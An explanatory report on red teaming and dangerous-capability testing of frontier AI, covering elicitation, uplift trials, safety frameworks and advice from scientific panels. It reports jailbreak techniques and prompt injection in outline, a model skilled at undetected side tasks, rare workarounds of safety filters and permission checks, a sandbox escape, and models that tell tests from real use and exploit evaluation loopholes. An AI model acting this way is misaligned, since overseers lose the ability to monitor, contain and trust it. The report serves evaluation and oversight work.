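# Red teaming and evaluation of advanced AI systems: what is recommended and how far it can be put into practice

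## What are red teaming and dangerous-capability evaluation?

Red teaming and dangerous-capability evaluation are ways of testing an artificial intelligence system for serious risks, usually before the public can use it. In red teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries, hunting for a system's weaknesses and adapting their attempts to that system. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers apply both mainly to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. Companies and governments partly rely on such evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than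 100 experts helped to prepare.

Red teaming is a method, and a dangerous capability is one of the things a tester may use it to look for. Another method is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets a tester compare models. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack might use either, or might give the model to volunteers and see how far they get. A red team can follow up a suspicious answer, which a benchmark cannot do because it puts the same tasks to every model. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a red team's findings depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds of attack they get, and that some researchers doubt whether red teaming gives reproducible results at all.

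The term "red teaming" is also used loosely. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a working definition, "structured testing to identify flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems", but reports that the field has no consensus on the exercise's scope, structure or assessment criteria. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses "red teaming" for the work of weapons specialists who tried to plan catastrophes with the model's help, and "beneficial" red teaming for that of biologists who used the model to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease.

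### Can it, will it, can someone make it?

Suppose a bookshop puts a chatbot on its website to recommend detective novels, with instructions never to reveal who committed the murder. The owner might first want to know whether the chatbot can name the murderer. To find out, she removes the instruction and asks directly, wording the question in several ways because a model that can answer correctly may still give a wrong answer to a badly worded question. This is a capability test, and testers call the work of wording the questions well "elicitation".

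The owner tests separately whether the chatbot does give endings away. She puts the instruction back, reads a few thousand ordinary conversations in which nobody is trying to trick the chatbot, and counts the spoilers. This measures a propensity, which is what the model tends to do.

Then she asks an employee to spend an afternoon trying to get the name out of it by any means he can think of. He poses as the novel's author, asks which characters are still free in the last chapter, and tries asking in Morse code. This is red teaming. It is also safeguard testing, because it tests whether the protective measures hold under attack. Testers call a prompt written to get past the safeguards a jailbreak.

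The three tests can easily give different results. A chatbot that cannot name the murderer will pass the other two only because of that inability, and may fail them after the next upgrade. One that has gone five thousand conversations without a slip may still fail when asked in Morse code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, cites a real system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to users who asked in Morse code. This weakness was discovered only after the system's release.

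Evaluators should also ask about uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. Red teaming alone does not measure this. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and the reports on them rarely include a comparison with what motivated people could do using an ordinary web search. If a jailbreak produces only what is already in a public textbook, the safeguard has failed, but this is weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

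### Capability and propensity

The gap between what a model can do and what it tends to do is wider for frontier models than in the bookshop example. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* links capability tests to the hazard a system poses, and propensity tests to the likelihood that the hazard turns into harm. It describes the science of both as being at an early stage.

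Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1 cover both capability and propensity. In capability tests, the model was among the most capable the company had examined at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The evidence on propensity, which came from monitoring everyday use by Anthropic's own staff, is reassuring on its face. Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and Anthropic judged that it was trying to finish the user's task in these cases rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

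The first finding somewhat weakens the second, though. If a model is good at covert work, a monitor may find little of it either because the model behaved well or because the monitor missed something. Anthropic itself treats the capability result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Whether capability or propensity deserves more attention depends on the harm. When a person misuses a model, the person supplies the intention, so the tester cares most about what the model can do and whether the safeguards will stop it. When the worry is that a model will act against its instructions without anyone asking it to, propensity matters most. Propensity is also harder to test, because a single success shows that a model has an ability, while a tendency is a frequency that can change with the setting.

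### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is one or more models plus everything a developer adds to make a usable product. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The bookshop owner could leave her chatbot's model alone and add a small program that deletes any message containing the murderer's name. This would make the system safer without changing the model's capability.

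Anthropic now sells the same model in two forms on this principle. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone may use Fable, which has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement for the successors it released in November.

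Readers of a test result need to know which version of the model was tested. For the September models, Anthropic tested the Mythos configuration to see underlying ability and the Fable configuration to see what an ordinary user would encounter. For some of the biology tests, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to answer scores badly whatever its ability. A reassuring result for Fable does not carry over to Mythos, or to stolen weights run without the filters, which is why Anthropic counts security against theft among its protections.

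### Where the practice came from

The term "red teaming" comes from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security later adopted the idea. An organisation uses hired attackers or its own staff to break into its networks, steal passwords and move from one machine to the next. The attackers then report how they did it so that the defenders can fix the weaknesses.

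Language models made attacks much easier to attempt, since the attacker mostly just types. In 2022 Anthropic paid crowd workers to provoke its chatbots into harmful answers. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let more than 50 outside experts probe the model, and a team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. That team later became METR, now one of the best-known outside evaluators. In November 2023, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers voluntarily committed to publish frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models.

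Red teaming has since grown in scale. Bengio and colleagues describe one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

### From a test result to a release

A developer trains a model on huge amounts of data for weeks or months, then refines it in a second stage called post-training, builds a system around it and releases the system. Testing runs alongside the later stages. Bengio and colleagues describe developers as alternating between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. Anthropic tests several snapshots taken during training and makes its final judgement on the version it intends to release, taking into account the trend across the earlier ones. Outside evaluators may also see an unfinished version. For example, METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, about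 seven weeks before the release.

Developers, government institutes and outside organisations such as METR all evaluate AI systems. The developer usually runs most of the tests. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published results from a government institute, the UK AI Security Institute, alongside its own.

A test result can affect a release only if someone has decided beforehand what would count as alarming. That decision starts with a threat model, which describes who could use a model to cause which harm, and by what steps. One of Anthropic's threat models concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophe. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold the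 model back. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for this threat, CB-1, if it can significantly help such people. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On two long tasks about obtaining a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company had decided in advance to treat anything above 0.80 on these tasks as notable. In a third kind of test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order, and it met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten.

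In the summary of its system card, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed pages it writes that the results support the view that the model may cross the threshold, and that it is difficult to be fully confident either way. In practice, it treated the threshold as crossed and applied the matching protections, including real-time filters, restricted access and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The company concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still restricted access to some advanced biology capabilities, as it had for the model's predecessor. Bengio and colleagues found the same practice at several developers in 2025: developers that could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold added safeguards as a precaution.

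Developers document this process in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which risks it tests for and what it will do at each capability threshold. A system card is the report it publishes with a model, including the safety test results. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the same threshold name can require different actions in different frameworks. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta does not release a model that reaches its "high" threshold, while OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls for a model that reaches its own "high" threshold. At "critical", Meta stops development, and OpenAI halts it until the safeguards meet a stricter standard.

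Test results sometimes keep a model off the market. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview, citing a large increase in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. But Anthropic ran the process and made the decision itself. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with cars, where a US government agency runs the crash tests, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. For frontier AI, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for pre-release checks on a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

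## How is a frontier model tested, step by step?

A developer testing a frontier model for a dangerous ability first writes down a threat model and chooses tasks it can measure. It then gets the model to perform as well as it can on those tasks, runs and scores the attempts, compares the scores with a threshold and decides about the release. Anthropic followed all of these steps in its biology assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. It had already treated earlier models as having reached the lower of its two thresholds, CB-1, so another result at that level was unlikely to change its plans. The open question was whether the model had reached CB-2, meaning it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

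### From a threat to a task

No one can directly test whether a model could help someone develop a weapon, because that would mean developing one. Testers have to break the process into stages and find safe tasks that need the same skills. Anthropic describes the process as long, with many points where a project can fail, and says it takes a lot of knowledge and skill. A model that answers one dangerous question well may be no use at the next stage, so Anthropic concentrates on whether the model can help someone through the whole process.

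Two of the CB-2 tests, which Anthropic built with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, run automatically. In one, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score for an undisclosed property. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as highly as possible. In the other, it must predict which of 1,000 altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble properly. Gene therapists use this virus to carry DNA into cells. Dyno has not published the sequences for either task, so the answers are very unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

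Anthropic regards both tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators, because a team designing a new pathogen would need these skills and many others. A poor score would therefore have been good evidence that CB-2 was still far off, but a good score does not show whether it is close.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* calls such stand-ins proxy tasks and proposes a way to check them. Researchers would describe every task by 18 features, such as its complexity, the chemistry it requires and how easily its effects could be reversed, and use these to calculate how similar any two tasks are. Before relying on a proxy for a dangerous task, they would test whether results on it predict results on harmless tasks that resemble it. The suggested pass mark, explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data, is fairly low because almost three-quarters could remain unexplained. The scheme is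 only an outline so far, and the numbers in its worked example are illustrative.

Proxy tests sometimes fail in practice. Anthropic plans to retire its test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past commercial screening. The automatic grader may reject approaches that would have worked and pass designs that would not function as a virus, so the company doubts that the scores are a good measure of real biological success.

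### Why elicitation decides the score

A model may score low either because it lacks the ability or because something about the test held it back. Elicitation is the attempt to remove the second cause. The tester may switch off the safeguards, improve the prompts, supply tools, allow more computing time, take the best of several attempts or train the model further on similar tasks.

The clearest example of how much this matters is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark unrelated to weapons. It is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, in *Astra 6.2’s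 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The model was the same both times, but the harness, the software that passes the task to the model and its moves back to the game, was different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses in its account of an earlier Astra model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

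ARC Prize ran the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
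| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness but hardly at all in the adapted one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, when it was puzzled by the low scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

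The right score depends on what the tester wants to know. To compare models, a tester needs the same set-up for all of them. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage did not do this, comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% from the adapted harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard one. A tester looking for danger should usually use the score from the best set-up that an attacker could realistically obtain. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous skill and the threshold were 90%, the standard harness would have produced a false negative for both Astra models, meaning a result that misses a real dangerous ability.

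The RNA test raises a similar doubt. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the same task. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, prices the tokens at $50 and a human specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. It estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and recommends that Anthropic give the model more computing resources or show how its score changes when it gets more.

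Anthropic also ran a more generous version of the test, in which each model received eight graded reports of an earlier model's attempts, 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure than it had without this help, which the company takes as a sign that the model is improving at learning from earlier attempts. That may be right, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of the reports, the extra time and the extra tokens.

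Switching off the safeguards can itself make the test results less reliable. The "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic used for most of the expert red teaming, still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic also suspects that this version's scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the finished model, and says that this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment.

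### Question sets and agent tasks

A question set is the quickest and cheapest kind of test. The developer puts the same questions to each version of a model and scores the answers against a key, which makes it easy to track progress through training. The score measures the model's knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence of whether anyone could use that knowledge. Small changes in the testing software can also change how models rank. When Anthropic updated its virology questions to work with newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic does not regard differences of this size as meaningful.

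In a long agent task, the model receives a goal and a set of tools and works towards the goal over many steps. The task runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside. Such a task can show whether the model notices and recovers from its own mistakes, which a single answer cannot. Long tasks take more effort to build and more computing to run, and the isolation is not always complete. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox and read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Such an escape can compromise security. It can also make the test score unreliable, because the model may find the answer in a file instead of working it out.

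Both CB-2 tasks were agent tasks. Since 2018, Dyno had given the RNA task to 57 of the strongest American specialists in machine learning for biology. Anthropic gave the model eight attempts and used two scores. The prediction score measured how closely the model's ranking of the sequences matched their true ranking, and the design score was the true value of the best sequence it proposed. Anthropic had set two thresholds in advance. To reach the lower one, the model's average score had to beat 75% of the human participants, and to reach the higher one, it had to beat the best of them.

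Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on both scores. On prediction, it also did better than 90% of the people, and one of its eight attempts beat all 57 of them. Anthropic concluded that the model matches top performers in the American labour market on tasks of this kind.

The virus shell test measured how likely the model was to rate a randomly chosen working shell above a randomly chosen faulty one. The threshold was the score from simply applying ESM-2, a publicly available model trained on proteins. Mythos 5.1 passed it by reasoning alone, without using ESM-2 or any training data. There is no human result for comparison.

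Automated tests also become less informative as models improve. Recent Claude models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. In biology, the model now scored above the thresholds on both automated CB-2 tests. Failing them would have been reassuring, but passing them settles little, so the decision depended mainly on human judges.

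### What expert red teams add

Anthropic recruited specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity, who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. They then rated each scenario on two scales. The uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The feasibility scale runs from 0 (critical gaps or fundamental errors at several steps) to 3 (a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes).

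An uplift rating of 4 corresponds closely to CB-2, and no expert has yet given any model a 4. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1 was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The experts rated the scenarios as largely feasible, but they had guided the model in producing them.

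The reviewers praised the model's command of the literature and its high-level planning, but found that it presented optimistic plans, dismissed real obstacles until challenged and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to question the model's advice caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Anthropic's own science fellows also took part for the first time. The model contributed a lot to their designs, but the plans were only marginally feasible, and the fellows had to draw on their own expertise to ask useful questions.

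A separate exercise tested whether the model could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included a specialist in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants told Anthropic that the task would have been impossible without the model. Their estimate is suggestive, but the exercise could not test it because every team had the model.

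Expert red teaming can find dangers that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but it is slow and expensive, and a small panel's results depend heavily on each expert's opinion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. When one of three experts gives the model a 0 and the other two rate it on par with a specialist, it is hard to know whether the first expert used the model badly or judged it more strictly.

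### Attacking the safeguards

The tests described so far are meant to show what a model can do without its safeguards. To attack the safeguards themselves, a tester may disguise a harmful request as fiction or authorised work, put it into code, or spread it over many turns that each look innocent. An attacker may also hide instructions in web pages or documents that a model reads for a user, a technique called prompt injection.

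Testers can run these attacks by hand or automate them. In automated red teaming, one model typically writes an attack, a second judges whether it worked, and the first uses the verdict to improve its next attempt. Automation lets developers try thousands of variations for little more than the price of the computing. Human testers are slower but can follow a hunch, while automated attackers tend to be better at varying a known trick than at inventing a new one. The count of successful automated attacks will be wrong if the judging model is too lenient or makes mistakes.

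Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and performed about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Safety instructions built into claude.ai, the company's public chat service, improved both results, so testing the model alone would have underestimated the protection there. On an outside benchmark, the model resisted prompt injection better than any earlier Claude model.

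For the public version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe cybersecurity category. This is weaker evidence than finding a jailbreak would be, because the result depends on how skilled the testers were and how much time they had.

Testers also have to count the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, because a filter that rejected everything would be impossible to get past but useless. Fable 5.1 has stronger cyber abilities, so Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepts that the model's filters will block some legitimate work. These filters still raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's.

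### Measuring uplift

Even a successful jailbreak doesn't show how much difference the model makes. Testers can measure that difference, called uplift, by subtracting performance with ordinary resources from performance with the model.

Imagine that the bookshop owner knows her chatbot can be tricked into naming a murderer, and wonders how much this matters. She gives 40 customers who have not read a famous detective novel ten minutes to find out who the murderer is. Twenty may use only a search engine, and the other 20 may also use the chatbot. Twelve people in the first group succeed and 14 in the second, so the uplift is 70% minus 60%, or 10 percentage points. She then repeats the experiment with 40 other customers and a forgotten novel that has been out of print for decades. One person succeeds without the chatbot and 11 succeed with it, so the uplift is 55% minus 5%, or 50 points.

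A red team that stopped as soon as the chatbot gave the name away would have reported the same result for both novels. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* objects to red teaming without a baseline for this reason. Anthropic's expert scale partly addresses the problem by setting 0 at what a web search could provide. But the experts estimate what they could have done without the model, whereas a controlled uplift trial has a second group of people work without it and measures how they do.

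*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* uses a ratio rather than a difference, dividing the score with the model by the score without it. This would give about 1.2 for the famous novel and 11 for the forgotten one. Because a ratio has no units, researchers can compare trials that use different scoring systems. For the earlier trials in the paper that have published ratios, the values range from 0.94 to 2.5.

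The two measures can give very different impressions when few people succeed unaided. If nobody in the first group found the name and one person in the second did, the difference would be only 5 percentage points, but the ratio would be infinite. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* treats an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This makes sense if the task is impossible without the model, but in a group of 20 people a zero may be due to chance. The difference, on the other hand, can make a large change look small. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but it means that ten times as many people can do the task. It seems safest to report both measures along with the raw scores.

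*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. Suppose the chatbot names the forgotten novel's murderer in 19 out of 20 tries when the owner questions it properly. The 11 successful customers may then have done little more than pass on its answer, and the other nine probably failed because they used it badly. The uplift could rise sharply once people learned to use the same model better.

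For weapons, researchers have to measure a safer task than the real one. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the key steps. Such a trial isolates the model's effect on planning far better than red teaming does, but a convincing plan does not show that its author could carry it out.

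As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trials for the six other developers in its comparison, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, however, lists earlier trials by OpenAI and Meta. The trials are hard to compare because companies choose different tasks, scoring criteria and ways of reporting.

Time is a large part of the difficulty. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* estimates that a large trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models change much faster. It suggests using earlier trials to learn how to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a full trial when the prediction passes a set level or as a spot check. The prediction relies on older models, so it might be wrong for a model that helps people in a new way. Anthropic already skips uplift trials for some models that do not advance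 the frontier. It lists such trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1, but the human tests it reports in detail had no group working without the model.

### From scores to a decision

On CB-2, the automated tests suggested that Mythos 5.1 had some of the skills the threat model requires, but the experts found it well short of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic gave more weight to the experts and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, partly because it tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It also occasionally misrepresented earlier research, although it almost never invented a citation. Better prompts and tools reduced some of the model's weaknesses, but persistent effort did not fix its lack of new ideas.

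*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably does not reach CB-2. It objects that Anthropic reported no outside check of this judgement, and says the same level of testing would be too shallow for more powerful models.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes what a model could do for a team, and no score in the assessment would have triggered it automatically. Mowshowitz (2026) complains about this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's system card. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have meant that it did, and doubts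 that such testing would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

A developer may judge a test inconclusive even when the model scores in the danger range. When Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, the model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and the people to be influenced were simulated. Both objections are fair, but they also mean that the test can no longer give a clear answer and that Anthropic needs a better test.

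OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about a cybersecurity threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability in the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with little human direction. OpenAI released it the same day with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published before the launch, explained that the most advanced cybersecurity functions would go first to a group of testers and then to more users for defensive work.

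## What do international and national scientific reports recommend?

The second *International AI Safety Report*, the best-known scientific report on AI safety, makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues say so at the beginning and again in section 3.2, on managing risk. When they write that developers use red teams, or that outside audits could help, they are reporting what companies do and what researchers have argued.

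In one of the report's forewords, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, presents model evaluations and capability thresholds as practical ways to reduce serious failures. The chapter on managing risk, however, finds only limited evidence on how well such practices work in the real world.

Several other documents do set priorities or give advice. They differ in whom they address and in how much they ask.

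### Who is advising whom

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, led the team of more than 30 people who wrote the resulting report and had full discretion over its content. An advisory panel nominated by the UN, the EU, the OECD and 29 countries, including China but not the United States, gave only technical feedback. Reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

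The first full edition came out in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that year, one in October on capabilities and their implications for risk, and one in November on safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, published in February 2026, focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops topics such as bias, privacy and copyright. It adds forecasts, scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and lists of evidence gaps.

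The most important new finding for testers is that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before, but still fairly often. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates Claude Mythos Preview and later models.

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda written mainly for scientists and their funders. More than 100 participants from developers, government institutes, universities and civil society met in May 2026 to update the previous year's edition. Casper and Mindermann (2026) call the result, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a scientific consensus rather than a policy document, although one chapter sorts the priorities by policy area.

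In California, Governor Gavin Newsom set up an expert group after vetoing a 2024 bill to regulate frontier models. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), draws on empirical research, historical cases and simulations to advise state officials. It offers principles and takes no position on any particular bill, according to the *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to implement the group's recommendations.

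The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel's mandate is to inform governments without prescribing policy. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence.

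*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written by a group working for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, makes the broadest set of recommendations. They are addressed to governments, companies, researchers and international bodies. Many of the contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, but the authors write that they do not speak for any country. The official Chinese counterpart is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of 2025, which Bengio and colleagues describe as voluntary guidance on classifying risks and choosing countermeasures.

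Britain's main official contribution is evidence from testing. Qiao and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together evaluation research on more than 30 frontier systems. They also list US federal memoranda on agencies' responsibilities and a federal standards initiative for AI agents. These US measures may shape how testing develops, but they are not scientific reviews like California's.

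### What the evidence says about current practice

In section 3.2, Bengio and colleagues divide risk management into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the process. Red teaming, benchmarks and audits are used to analyse and evaluate risks. Bengio and colleagues also list field testing, in which people try a system in a real working environment, because laboratory results may not hold there.

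Their main warning about red teaming is that finding no problems does not show that the risk is low, since bugs often escape notice, particularly when the red team has little access or few resources. A government that wanted to require red teaming would need to know how much access and how many resources are enough, but the section gives no minimum for either.

An audit is a formal review of a model's performance and effects, or of whether a company follows its own policies and outside standards. The two kinds can have different results, because a developer might run every test it promised and still release a dangerous model if it chose the wrong tests.

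Many researchers expect reviews to find more risks when independent people take part, and some argue that outside audits could make up for the weaknesses of voluntary self-governance. But few outsiders have checked whether developers follow their safety frameworks. The frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept some of them much better than others. The frameworks also usually lack the numerical limits on acceptable risk that aviation and nuclear power use.

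Because every safeguard has flaws, Bengio and colleagues discuss "defence in depth", which means using several independent layers of protection. Suppose the bookshop owner instructs her chatbot to keep the murderer's name secret, adds a filter that deletes the name, and has an employee check each message before it goes out. If each layer misses one attempt in ten, and the failures are independent, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three.

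How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they fail independently. If every Morse code message that fools the chatbot also fools the filter, the two layers protect no better than one, and one attempt in a hundred gets through. Testers therefore need to attack the layers together as well as separately. For biological weapons, some layers can lie outside the AI system, such as controls on the materials an attacker would need.

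Section 3.2 gives governments a good catalogue of tools, but it can't show how much each one improves safety. It acknowledges this gap and attributes it partly to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

This leaves policymakers with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that do not work, but people may suffer serious harm while policymakers wait for conclusive evidence. The choice is harder than usual with AI because the best systems improve from month to month, while major laws typically take years.

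Thresholds for training compute are an example of the risk in acting early. Some governance schemes apply stricter requirements to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it run for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not measure.

The United Nations panel gives more attention to the risk of waiting. In its version of the dilemma, governments need evidence to decide but may get it too late. It leaves out the other half of the original problem, Bengio and colleagues' warning that a badly chosen early measure can also do harm. Someone who reads only the panel's summary might therefore conclude that earlier action is always safer.

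Casper and Mindermann suggest that transparency and early risk assessment can help. They cite a study of posts in a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where discussion of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists first reported on it. Such posts are easy to collect and can help researchers decide what to investigate, though they do not prove that a product causes harm.

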